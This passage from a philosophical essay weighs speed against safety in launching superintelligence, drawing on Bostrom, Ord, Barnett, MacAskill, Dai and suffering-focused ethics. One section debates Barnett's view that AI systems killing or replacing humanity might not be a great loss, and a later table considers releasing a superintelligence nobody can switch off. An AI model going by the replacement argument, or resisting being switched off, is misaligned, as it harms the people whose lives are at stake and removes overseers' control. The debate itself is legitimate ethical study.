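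Bostrom writes mainly for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, but he thinks many other people should care about the waste too. They need to accept, roughly, that one person's happiness doesn't count for less when many others are happy, and that a good life counts as much in the distant future as it does now.

So far this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. On these figures, helping humanity reach the stars one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity could.

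### Why the argument turns towards safety

Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, because humanity might never reach the stars at all. An existential catastrophe would take away the whole future, whereas a delay would take away only the first part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

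He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that a civilization spread across the stars would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. If it started ten million years late, it would lose 1% of its value. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point gains the same amount in expectation. That reduction in risk therefore justifies a delay of up to ten million years, or longer if the future is longer. If humanity has only a 50% chance of success anyway, a delay loses half as much value on average, and the break-even point rises to twenty million years.

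The delay and the catastrophe each take away a share of the same future, so the size of its population cancels out of the comparison. Someone who thinks Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ is a million times too high still arrives at ten million years. The population figures matter only when we compare future people with people alive today.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, reaches a similar answer from physics. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even a ship travelling at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. That distance shrinks by about one light year each year. Of the roughly 20 billion galaxies still within reach, about three become unreachable each year. Ord puts the yearly loss at one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02%, fifty million years 1%, and a billion years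 about 20%. These shares are much the same for ships travelling at only a few percent of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord says the limits may not hold if the expansion turns out not to accelerate.

Each year of delay loses us three galaxies, but in his book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued against a "grand strategy of haste" because the loss should be measured as a share of our potential. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in five billion. It is also worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster, or what people do in each galaxy better, by the same proportion.

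For someone who counts only existing people, each year of delay must lower extinction risk by almost 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. On Ord's figure, the required reduction is about one forty-millionth as large for someone who counts all future people. The 62 million people who die each year still count, but they barely change the total when each century could hold 10²³ lives. Critics object most to this part of the argument.

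Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe to include anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If people need superintelligence to settle the stars, a permanent ban on it would be such a catastrophe. A ten-year pause with a 2% chance of becoming permanent would therefore have to lower launch risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile.

### The same paper on people now alive

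The 2003 paper also covers the person-affecting view, on which the conclusion is much less one-sided. Bostrom first supposes that nobody alive in 2003 will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive. He calls this a large disaster, but one roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would therefore be very important, but it would not outrank everything else.

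Bostrom then considers whether some people now alive might benefit after all. Medicine might one day stop ageing, and technological forecasts are so unreliable that he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Those people might then live for billions of subjective years, with far greater mental powers than ours. He sees no clear reason why each extra year of life must be worth less than the last, as each extra dollar is. If extra years keep their value, even a 1% chance is worth a great deal to people now alive.

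They would then want humanity to avoid catastrophe, and they would also want to survive until the benefits arrive. So Bostrom says that someone who holds this view should put some emphasis on speed, balancing the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying before the benefits come, while someone who counts everyone equally should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. His 2026 model is a detailed attempt at this balance.

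People born later hardly affect the comparison between a hasty launch and a slow one. Bostrom notes in a footnote that almost anything that changes the far future also changes which sperm meets which egg, so the two launches would produce different people.

### When hurrying also brings the end closer

The astronomical waste argument assumes that natural processes determine when humanity's future ends. Stars burn out and galaxies recede on a fixed schedule, so a civilization that starts a year late loses a year. Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (June 2024) considers what happens if humanity causes its own end instead.

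Suppose that humanity mostly does better over time, and that a burst of progress moves its whole trajectory one year earlier. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's quality and gains a year at the final quality, which may be far higher. But if the end comes from a technology that destroys its inventors soon after they discover it, faster progress brings the end forward too, so humanity skips a year at today's quality and gains nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving, which lets you hear the best songs sooner but leaves you with one fewer song overall.

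If v₀ is the value of a year now and v₁ is the value of a year at the end, advancing progress by a year gains v₁ − v₀ when the end date is fixed and loses v₀ when the end also comes a year earlier. If the chance of a fixed end date is p, the expected gain is p × v₁ − v₀. So if the final years are ten times as good as the present, advancing progress has positive expected value when the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress, and says he has not shown progress to be bad.

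In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a more mathematical treatment, Ord points out that advancing progress by a year is worth at most about one very good year, whether the future lasts a million years or a billion, while preventing extinction is worth the whole future. He adds that a delay has the opposite effect of an advance, so where hurrying is bad, a short delay is good.

Ord's argument is about all progress at once, while AI companies are speeding up one part of it. If superintelligence is the invention most likely to end humanity, launching it sooner gives humanity less time. But a successful launch might also protect humanity from other dangers. Ord doubts that progress can reduce natural risk by much, since the fossil record suggests that nature has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out per century. Even so, a year of risk at that upper limit would reduce the expected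 future by one part in 100,000, which is 50,000 times the share lost each year to receding galaxies. He thinks human-made dangers are larger still.

For those who care most about the long future, the main drawback of waiting is therefore the risk that something else kills us first. The table's third row shows how much this matters if we assume, for illustration, that such dangers pose a total risk of 0.1% a year and that a successful launch would end them.

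| What a year's delay costs | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people only | about 0.8 percentage points |
| Galaxies slipping out of reach | 0.00000002 points |
| Other existential dangers at 0.1% a year | about 0.1 points |

Bostrom's figure of ten million years shows only that wasted starlight is a poor reason to hurry, not that humanity could safely wait that long. If other dangers are as high as in the third row, even someone who counts all future people should stop waiting once another year of safety research would lower the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

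### If AI replaced humanity

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, denies that Bostrom's argument applies to AI. He thinks longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have confused two kinds of disaster. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a dead or barely habitable planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would probably keep running and might go on to build a civilization and settle the galaxy. Barnett calls the second kind a "catastrophe of replacement". He agrees that killing eight billion people would be terrible, but argues that the vast future population would still exist, as AIs. He concludes that the risk falls on the same people whom AI might save, and that we should weigh it against the deaths that delay would cause.

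In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay about AIs that do not share human preferences, Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species as such, which he calls *human species preservationism*. He thinks it doesn't rest on utilitarianism, since a utilitarian shouldn't mind which species enjoys the good lives. Someone with this preference might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, letting billions of people die, to lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point.

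The charge is fair against people who care about human DNA for its own sake, but many longtermists don't. Bostrom's larger figure consists entirely of simulated people, so he can't be insisting that future people be biological. Many longtermists worry instead that the AIs might feel nothing, or might fill the galaxy with things that nobody has reason to value. Someone who simply wants humanity to continue may not be a utilitarian, but that doesn't make them wrong.

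David Denkenberger pointed out in a comment on Barnett's essay that the loss stays at eight billion lives only if a future run by AIs is worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. If one were even slightly better, the difference over billions of years would be astronomical. Barnett answered that humans may lose control sooner or later anyway, so preventing a takeover now might gain only a few more centuries of human control, which is negligible on a cosmic scale. Denkenberger replied that a small chance of keeping control permanently is enough. If that chance is one in a billion and the human future is 1% better, then with 10²³ lives at stake the difference is still worth 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the present population.

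Denkenberger wins this exchange, but the same arithmetic would favor replacement if the AIs' future were likely to be 1% better. Both sides therefore have to say which future they expect to be better, and the answer depends largely on whether the AIs would be conscious. Bostrom described a world of marvellous technology with nobody there to experience it as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry wrongly treats biology as special. The essay on unaligned AIs notes that many people consider octopuses conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different animals, it may arise in sophisticated machines too. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

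This is a reasonable case that AIs could be conscious, but it leaves a lot of doubt. Even a 30% chance that the AIs would feel nothing removes 30% of the expected value of their future, unless they might also have richer experiences than ours. Dylan Richardson, another of Barnett's readers, suggested that AI minds might be far stranger than people assume. They might have brief experiences during each task, or feel pain that stops only when a human approves, and they might never form a civilization.

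The AIs' values also matter. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks people who welcome AI successors are picturing them as our children, when it is just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. The essay on unaligned AIs replies that achieving even a strange goal can be satisfying, as getting a luxury watch is for some humans. It adds that AIs trained on human writing would probably absorb many human ideas about what is worth having.

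The essay also doubts that humans would do much better. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and most of the conscious creatures people bring into existence are raised for food. The essay expects that if AI did what humans wanted, most of the new wealth would go to consumption by people already alive.

This is the best argument on Barnett's side, because it lowers the value of the future that safety work is supposed to protect. But it assumes that people's values would not change over centuries of wealth and argument, and advocates of a long reflection hope to change them. Replacing humans with AIs is also harder to reverse than waiting, because surviving humans can still create AI successors if they come to believe those successors would live better lives, while no humans will be left to put things right if AIs replace them and the result is bad.

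Not every disaster involving AI leads to replacement, either. Toby Tremlett, a third reader, observed that someone could use a fairly limited AI to make a biological weapon. If the weapon killed everyone, the power plants would soon stop, and so would the AI. Bostrom's argument applies to this case as fully as to the asteroid. It also applies if a small group used AI to take power permanently, because humans might lose most of what their future could have been, even though they would survive.

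### Predicting a billion years

Barnett also thinks nobody can predict effects over such long periods. Experts who have studied housing for decades still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years. Nobody would accept a devastating war now because someone calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. He thinks anyone who asks people alive today to accept the harms of delay must show that the delay would change the far future permanently and in a predictable direction.

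Longtermists answer that the long-term effects of extinction are unusually predictable. As Ord explains, extinction could happen soon, people could prevent it, and nothing could reverse it afterwards. Longtermists therefore need to forecast only the coming decades. Charlie Guthmann similarly told Barnett that nobody five million years ago could have predicted human history in detail, but an observer who knew that humans were coming might have guessed that chimpanzees would do badly.

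Still, the size of the benefit depends on a long-range forecast. Preventing extinction in this century secures a billion years only if humanity also survives the centuries after it. If the danger of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity would last a thousand years on average, and reducing today's risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. Longtermists therefore need reasons to expect the danger to fall. One, from Ord, is that a civilization spread over many planets and stars could survive disasters that would destroy any one of them. But he also warns that such a civilization's values might drift until something very different had replaced it.

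Guthmann also complained that Barnett claims ignorance about the harms of AI but treats its benefits as guaranteed. Barnett has an answer, since medical benefits within a few decades are easier to foresee than anything in the next billion years. But extinction in the next few decades would also be a near-term effect, so it belongs in the comparison even if we ignore the far future.

### Very small chances of very large gains

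Bostrom writes that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. Taken literally, this leads to recommendations that few people would accept. Suppose a policy would cause 600 million deaths and lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If 10²³ future lives are at stake, the policy saves 10¹⁴ lives on average, so this reasoning strongly favors it. Many people would conclude that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number is a bad way to make decisions.

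Some decision theorists agree and look for a different rule. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a weaker one, which rejects an option only if another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Considered in isolation, a sure but modest benefit and a long shot don't dominate each other, because the first has the better chance of reaching modest levels and the second has the better chance of reaching high ones. But if we care about the total value in the universe, most of that total is unknown to us, because the universe may be many times larger than the part we can see. Once we add this uncertainty to both options, a favorable gamble often dominates the safe choice, though usually not when the chance of winning is extremely small. The proposal thus keeps much of Bostrom's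 reasoning without requiring the most extreme bets, though it is odd that the contents of unreachable galaxies should affect what we ought to do here.

Governments' decisions about AI rarely involve chances as small as one in a billion. Supporters of a pause usually expect it to lower the risk by whole percentage points, and people take chances of that size seriously when they buy insurance or choose a surgeon. The objection to acting on tiny chances is stronger for a single donor or voter, whose own effect on the risk is very small.

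The case for safety does not depend on a future of 10²³ lives. Someone who distrusts astronomical numbers might value humanity's entire future at only ten times the lives of everyone now alive. Extinction would then be as bad as 88 billion deaths, and each percentage point of extinction risk as bad as 880 million. A decade's delay that lowered the risk by one point would lose at most about 620 million lives, so it would be worthwhile. Barnett rejects this trade because he thinks the AIs' future would make up for the loss of ours and because he doubts that ten years of waiting would lower the risk by even one point, either of which would be reason enough.

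## The case for waiting until values are clearer

Launching a superintelligence could be a disaster even if it goes as planned, because the plan could be bad. Suppose someone had built an obedient superintelligence in 1750. Its owners would probably have used it to run sugar plantations more profitably and to make sure no slave revolt succeeded. Safety research could not have prevented this, because the machine would have been doing what its owners wanted. Some people think we are in a similar position today, and that humanity should put off its largest decisions until it better understands what is worth wanting.

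### The long reflection

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, who call it the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, people reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a low level and keep it there (MichaelA, 2020, *What is existential security?*). Keeping it low is harder, since even a small risk would eventually lead to catastrophe if it never fell. If the risk started at 1% a century and people cut it by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

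In the second phase, the long reflection, humanity is safe and takes its time to work out which future would be best. It starts creating that future only in the third phase. Ord hopes people would find the true answer, if moral questions have one. Otherwise he would settle for the answer people would reach under an ideal process of reflection or, if they still disagreed, the best compromise among their views. In a note discussed in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord imagines people with different worldviews dividing up the galaxies. MacAskill has described a similar compromise, in which part of civilization pursues art and ordinary flourishing while another part pursues pure bliss.

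Nobody knows how long this reflection would take. Ord suggests centuries or more. In one 2018 interview, MacAskill pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million years (both quoted in MichaelA 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). He compared the period to the time a young person spends thinking before choosing a career. If civilization could last a billion years, 10,000 years would be the same share of its life as seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years would be about a month.

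Ord wants ordinary life to continue while people reflect. He compares the period to the Renaissance, when scholars and artists worked on large projects for centuries while everybody else got on with other things. People could do new things before they finished reflecting, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal before each irreversible step. In the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord complained that some critics attack a ban on all new technology, which neither he nor MacAskill proposed. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy.

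Ord also said there that he had pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, and thought that MacAskill had too. He argues that humanity doesn't have to accept the danger of building superintelligence, and that in a well-run world people would develop narrower, safer tools such as theorem provers. In his version, the wait would ideally last thousands of years. Everyone now alive would die before it ended unless ordinary medicine stopped ageing first.

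MacAskill has since loosened the proposal. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a January 2026 essay for the research institute Forethought, he says he thinks people should aim for viatopia, his term for a society that has not decided on its final goal but is well placed to reach an excellent future. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. He adds that it might not need to last very long, since superintelligent systems could do an enormous amount of thinking. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of his colleagues, suggests that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

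Under Ord's version, existing people would give up whatever superintelligence would do for them. Under MacAskill's, sick people would still get their cures, but it works only if the launch goes well and nobody then uses the new system to settle everything at once. In 2018, MacAskill called it reckless to tell an obedient AI to figure out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AIs supply arguments while people make the judgments, perhaps handing some decisions to AIs over a very long period.

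### Moral error and lock-in

MacAskill's main reason for reflection is humanity's record of confident moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill infers that we are probably making equally serious errors. *For A Deep Reflection* applies the point to space. If people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Settlers sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and settlers today might take factory farming.

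Well-meaning people could also do great harm by acting on a mistaken theory. In population ethics, totalism measures a population by adding up everyone's welfare, so it can imply that we should create enormous numbers of barely happy minds. Under a critical-level theory, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold, and subtracts value if its welfare is below it. If the critical-level theory is right, a future that totalists would think wonderful could be terrible. Serious philosophers defend both, and being kind and careful is not enough to satisfy both.

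This argument doesn't require objective moral truth. Someone who thinks values are a matter of attitude can still want to avoid choices they would reject after more thought. The argument does assume that reflection tends to improve people's values, which past mistakes alone don't show. Ord thinks politics, religion and civil society have improved morality along with philosophy, so he thinks the best plan is to keep that messy process going and prevent anyone from cutting it short.

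The other main reason for waiting is the danger of cutting moral reflection short. Past moral mistakes could be corrected because the people who made them eventually died, lost wars or lost arguments. Lock-in would prevent later generations from changing the values or institutions they inherited. A government with an AI-run army and police force could stay in power without its soldiers' consent, and it would not have to listen to anyone's moral arguments.

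MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to force decisions of this kind on people very quickly. They think AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like at ten times its actual speed. Because people would not have thought any faster, it would have been as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

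MacAskill and Moorhouse use this to argue for preparing early, and say they are not claiming that faster progress would be worse overall. But if the problem is that people will have too little time to decide, slowing down is an obvious way to give them more.

Until values are clearer, MacAskill wants people to commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as knowledge, empathy and cooperation. Ord considers a rule of keeping as many options open as possible, but notes that deliberate extinction is one of those options and would close all the others. He suggests making extinction very hard to choose but not impossible, for instance by requiring a large supermajority, so that humanity would not end itself by accident but could still choose to if it became convinced that this was right.

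### Dai's case that people are not ready

Dai thinks people are too flawed to build powerful AI, supervise it or serve as the model for its values, and that fixing these flaws will take a long time and may not succeed. Dai objects that the name "long reflection" makes the problem sound too easy, as though people were basically sound and only needed more time to think. If that were true, well-behaved AIs could do much of the thinking for us and we could soon proceed.

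According to Dai, every major moral theory has serious problems, and people are bad at both philosophy and long-range strategy without realizing it. Dai's examples include FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, whose founder had planned to do good with its profits. People also want power and status, and much of their moral talk is a competition for status in which careful thinkers often lose. Flattery, hero worship and persuasive but mistaken philosophies lead them astray too. Dai therefore thinks it wouldn't be enough to make AI obedient or to have the right people win the race to build it.

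Dai's hope is based on the progress people have made on these problems over a very long time, for reasons that nobody fully understands. If people preserve the conditions for that progress and give no person or machine the power to derail it, they may one day be fit to reshape the universe.

Ord agreed with so much of this that he called it part of the same project, though he didn't see how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. They disagree more about what should come first. Ord would secure humanity against catastrophe before the reflection begins, and he expects any traps during the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice. Dai replies that flawed people cannot be secure, because they might reason their way into bad values or become overconfident and stop the process too early. Dai is probably right that security could not be complete at the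 start. But people can't spend centuries fixing their flaws in a world that is likely to destroy itself, so some protection against catastrophe has to come first.

One reader of the essay asked how anyone will know when humans are safe. This is a hard question for Dai, who supports an AI pause but thinks the name doesn't make clear what the pause is for or when it should end. A correction that ends when people are wise enough has the same problem, since people judging their own wisdom may be badly overconfident. Another reader thought fraud explained FTX better than bad philosophy did, and that humanity's worst weakness was its inability to cooperate on a large scale. Dai mentions that weakness only in passing, because the list focuses on flaws that AI assistance or greater intelligence would not easily fix.

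### Whether to pause early or late

Dai wants a pause as soon as possible. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Dai that he would rather have an international pause in two years than an immediate one. By then, AI systems could help solve the problems the pause was meant to address, which he thought might make it ten times as useful. Davidson assumed that the world's willingness to pause was limited and could be used up. He doubted that a pause soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved anything.

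Dai answered that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would make a later one easier by putting inspectors and agreements in place and setting a precedent. Davidson accepted that this could happen, but worried that if an early pause produced nothing useful, people would be less willing to try again.

Dai and Davidson disagree more deeply about whether AI will help with philosophy. AI companies train systems on huge amounts of data or on tasks with quick, easy feedback, and Dai points out that philosophy offers little of either. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no similar check exists for an argument about the value of a happy life. So AI might speed up weapons research and persuasion more than moral understanding. It might even slow moral understanding down by producing plausible arguments faster than people can judge them. Davidson replied that AI systems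 had seemed fairly good at philosophy so far, and that AI could speed it up a great deal because it needs no slow laboratory experiments. Dai has granted elsewhere that philosophy might speed up more than science for this reason.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* adds a practical reason to pause early. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, companies would lose much more money by stopping. One person with a good model might also be able to continue research that used to take a team, so a ban would be harder to enforce.

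Dai also thinks the second decade of a pause might be worth as much as the first. Suppose a good future requires people to solve four separate problems, and the chance of failing at each is 50% now and halves with every ten years of work. The chance of solving any one problem rises from 50% to 75% in the first decade and to 88% in the second, so the second decade adds half as much. But the chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%. The example is invented, and it assumes steady progress on philosophy, which Dai doubts people know how to make.

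### What it is worth to find out first

Economists have defined precisely what people gain by keeping an option open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) analyzes the development of wild land whose future value is unknown. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who leave the trees standing can still build the road next year, but if they cut the trees down and people turn out to value the forest highly, they can't get it back. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

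These planners overlook what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how it relates to a similar idea about firms, which may do better to wait before making an investment they can't recover. The case for waiting is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices, and less general when planners can develop a little land now and more later.

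The same reasoning applies to moral uncertainty. Imagine that people can fill a distant galaxy with enormous numbers of barely happy minds, and that nobody could reverse this. Filling the galaxy is worth +100 if moral theory A is true and −150 if theory B is true. People are 80% confident in A and 20% confident in B. If they act now, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50. If they wait until they know which theory is true, they will go ahead only if it is A, so the expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80. Being able to wait is therefore worth 30, because it avoids a 20% chance of losing 150.

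The option is worth more to people who are less sure. At 60% confidence in A, acting now and never acting are equally good, and the option is worth 60. At 99% confidence, it is worth only 1.5. So the case for waiting is weak for anyone who is almost certain of their moral views, as Aristotle might have been.

The calculation assumes that waiting costs nothing and that people will certainly reflect and act on what they learn. Let p be the probability that they do, and suppose that otherwise they act just as they would have acted now. Let c be the cost of the delay, on the same scale as the other values. Waiting is then worth

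80p + 50(1 − p) − c = 50 + 30p − c

which is better than acting now only when 30p is greater than c. If p is 50%, people should accept a cost of up to 15. If p is 10%, they should accept a cost of up to 3. Reflection has to happen and people also have to heed it, so p can be low even when each of these is fairly likely. With a 50% chance of each, p is 25% and the most that people should pay is 7.5. The size of c depends on how many deaths an earlier launch would prevent, among other things, and estimates of both c and p vary widely.

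Waiting is worthwhile only if people can learn something that could change their decision. Suppose reflection gives the right verdict only 90% of the time, whichever theory is true. The option is then worth 19 instead of 30. If the verdict is right 70% of the time, the option is worth nothing, because people who started out 80% confident in A would still do better to go ahead after a verdict for B. In this example, reflection is useful only if it is right more than about 73% of the time. A few years of inconclusive argument could sacrifice a great deal without changing anyone's decision.

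Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. Moral knowledge doesn't always arrive that way. One of Dai's readers imagines a schoolchild who wants to be a doctor, trains for over ten years, and finds out in the first month of work that they hate it. More thinking beforehand would not have helped, but a few weeks in a hospital might have. Similarly, a society could learn about new ways of living from small trials it can end, while still waiting to make the permanent choice.

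The act must also be hard to undo. If people could clean up the galaxy after discovering that B is true, reducing the loss from 150 to 20, acting now would be worth 76 and the option only 4. People should then act now and correct mistakes as they find them.

Finally, the people who learn must still be in control when it is time to decide. In the formula, people whose reflection fails are no worse off than if they had acted at once, apart from the loss from waiting, c. But during a long wait, a dictator or a reckless company might take the decision away from them. If whoever took over did nothing of value with the galaxy, waiting would be worth only 80p − c, and even with c at zero, p would have to be above 62.5% for waiting to be better than acting at once. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes the related objection that the worst futures are mostly ones in which thoughtful people have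 already lost control.

### Which decisions people could not undo

Launching a superintelligence is one of many decisions that the AI transition would bring, and some of the others are easy to reverse.

| Decision | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|
| Using a medicine that AI designed | Usually, by withdrawing it |
| Automating an industry | Mostly, at some cost |
| Keeping a superintelligent system confined for testing | Yes, as long as the confinement holds and nobody steals it |
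| Publishing the design of a new weapon | No |
| Creating millions of digital minds with legal rights | Hardly, since shutting them down might be killing |
| Dividing up the resources of space | Hardly, once the owners can defend their claims |
| Letting one group take power with the help of superintelligence | Probably not |
| Releasing a superintelligence that nobody can switch off | No |

The first three rows give little reason to wait for moral reflection, although people may want to wait for ordinary safety reasons. The other rows do give a reason to wait for it, but mostly to delay the particular decision.

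It is harder to say whether the launch itself is irreversible. If people could launch a system, watch it, and switch it off when they disliked the results, they could treat the launch as a trial, and only the later steps would have to wait. MacAskill's version works in that case. If a launch would probably put either the system or its owners beyond anyone's control, then it is already the irreversible act, and Ord and Dai have good reason to want the reflection to come first. Many people who disagree about waiting may therefore agree on ethics but disagree about whether a superintelligence could be switched off.

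Waiting can also have irreversible effects, and the OECD makes the general point that both costs and benefits may be irreversible. A pause is easy to end in principle, but ending it can't bring back people who died during it. And a pause that slowly turned into a permanent ban would not keep humanity's options open.

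## Suffering-focused ethics and the suffering that delay prolongs

Ending a pause would not undo the pain that people and animals felt while it lasted. The arguments for speed have mostly been about deaths. In Bostrom's models, a man who dies in his sleep loses as much as a woman who spends four months dying of bone cancer without morphine. Some philosophers think her four months of suffering matter far more than anything he lost.

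*Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) describes suffering-focused ethics as a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. People who hold these views worry mainly about severe suffering, such as torture or the grief of someone whose whole family has just been murdered, and much less about ordinary discomfort.

### Strong, weak and rule-based versions

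Suppose a festival would give ten thousand people a wonderful weekend, but one worker would suffer burns that torment her for a year. Strong negative utilitarians think that only suffering counts, and that the right act is the one that results in the least suffering. They would cancel the festival even if the worker only got a blister. Weak negative utilitarians count the pleasure too, but give it less weight. They would accept the blister, and some would accept the burns if the audience were large enough. Others, such as the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, think happiness has value but cannot make up for the very worst misery. On that view the blister is acceptable, but no audience is large enough to justify burns that are bad enough.

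Jamie Mayerfeld thinks we have a duty to relieve suffering, but that other duties and rights can sometimes override it. Ragnar Ohlsson proposed that benefits to people whose lives would be acceptable anyway can never justify killing someone, causing unbearable suffering, or failing to save a person from either. This rule would forbid launching a dangerous AI to enrich people who are already comfortable. It would also forbid leaving patients to die so that later generations with acceptable lives could have better ones.

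Karl Popper thought governments should fight misery and leave the pursuit of happiness to private life. Richard Ryder would help whoever suffers most and refuses to add up the suffering of different individuals, which matters a great deal when the sufferers include trillions of fish.

### Reasons and objections

Knutsson and Vinding appeal to urgency. If one person is starving and another is content but could feel even better, only the starving person needs help urgently. We call famines and fires emergencies, but never a missed chance to make a happy person happier. Severe suffering also has a victim, who may find it unbearable and never agreed to it, whereas there is no victim when a happy person is never born.

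Knutsson and Vinding also doubt that anything has positive value in itself. They think the best a life can be is free of problems. To them, empty space is peaceful and lacks nothing, whereas Bostrom sees the light of unused stars as an enormous waste. Few people believe that their best experiences were merely free of problems, but Knutsson and Vinding say their case doesn't depend on rejecting positive value.

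The appeal to urgency is most convincing when the alternative is to create new happy people, and less so when existing people stand to lose good things they already have. In a footnote, Knutsson and Vinding limit their comparison to creating good things, since keeping them may partly involve avoiding deprivation and frustrated wishes. Someone who dies during a delay loses a life they already had, so a person could accept the argument from urgency and still think saving lives matters a lot.

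Thomas Hurka objects that negative utilitarians would prefer an empty world to one where billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache. Knutsson and Vinding reply that rival theories have worse implications in cases like this, and that nobody ever has to choose between whole worlds. Neither reply makes that preference much more plausible. A better answer is to give up the claim that happiness can never outweigh suffering and apply it only to extreme suffering, which allows choosing the happy world. Defenders of this weaker view then have to explain where extreme suffering begins, and why pleasure can outweigh a pain just below that threshold but not one that is barely worse.

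An older objection is that strong negative utilitarians ought to kill everyone painlessly if they could, because the dead don't suffer. Knutsson and Vinding answer that this applies only to some versions, since a view can forbid the killing if it includes a right to life or holds that death harms the person who dies. They add that ordinary utilitarians, who subtract suffering from happiness, should be willing to kill everyone if much happier beings would take their place. This is a fair reply to ordinary utilitarians, but it doesn't help against people who reject both theories. Knutsson and Vinding are inclined to reject a theory that recommends immoral acts.

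### How much a death counts

If only felt suffering matters, the 62 million deaths a year are not bad in themselves, but the illness before them, the grief afterwards and the harm to people who relied on the dead are. *Estimation of the demand for palliative care*, a study of a Peruvian hospital, cites an estimate that 25.5 million of the 56.2 million people who died in 2015 needed palliative care, which relieves the pain and distress of serious illness. On the suffering-focused view, a cure for cancer would still do great good, while a drug that only stopped healthy old people from dying suddenly would be worth much less.

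Other suffering-focused views give death more weight. If frustrated wishes are bad for people, death is bad for anyone who wants to live. Mayerfeld counts avoiding an untimely death among our fundamental interests, and weak negative utilitarians count the happiness the dead person would have had. Even on the strictest view, a death can increase total suffering, because people often prevent suffering in others. The death toll therefore carries almost no direct weight on the strictest views but keeps much of its weight on the moderate ones.

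### How many people and animals are suffering now

Researchers define serious health-related suffering as pain or distress that patients cannot relieve without professional help, as Scimex's *Global demand for palliative care has risen by 74%* explains. TecScience's *Palliative Care That Transforms Life, Not Just Death* reports that more than 73 million people lived with it in 2021, four in five of them in low- and middle-income countries. *Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (2025) estimates that 61 million people endured at least six billion days of such suffering in 2015, or about a hundred days each.

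Mental illness affects far more people. The World Health Organization estimates that 332 million people had depression in 2021. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990-2023*, published in May 2026, puts the number with any mental disorder at 1.17 billion (range 1.06 to 1.31 billion). The larger total is a poor measure of suffering because it includes autism and attention deficit disorder, which don't always make people unhappy. It also relies partly on models, because 75 countries have no data of their own, according to a psychologist quoted in *Nearly 1.2 billion people worldwide suffer from mental health disorders* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026).

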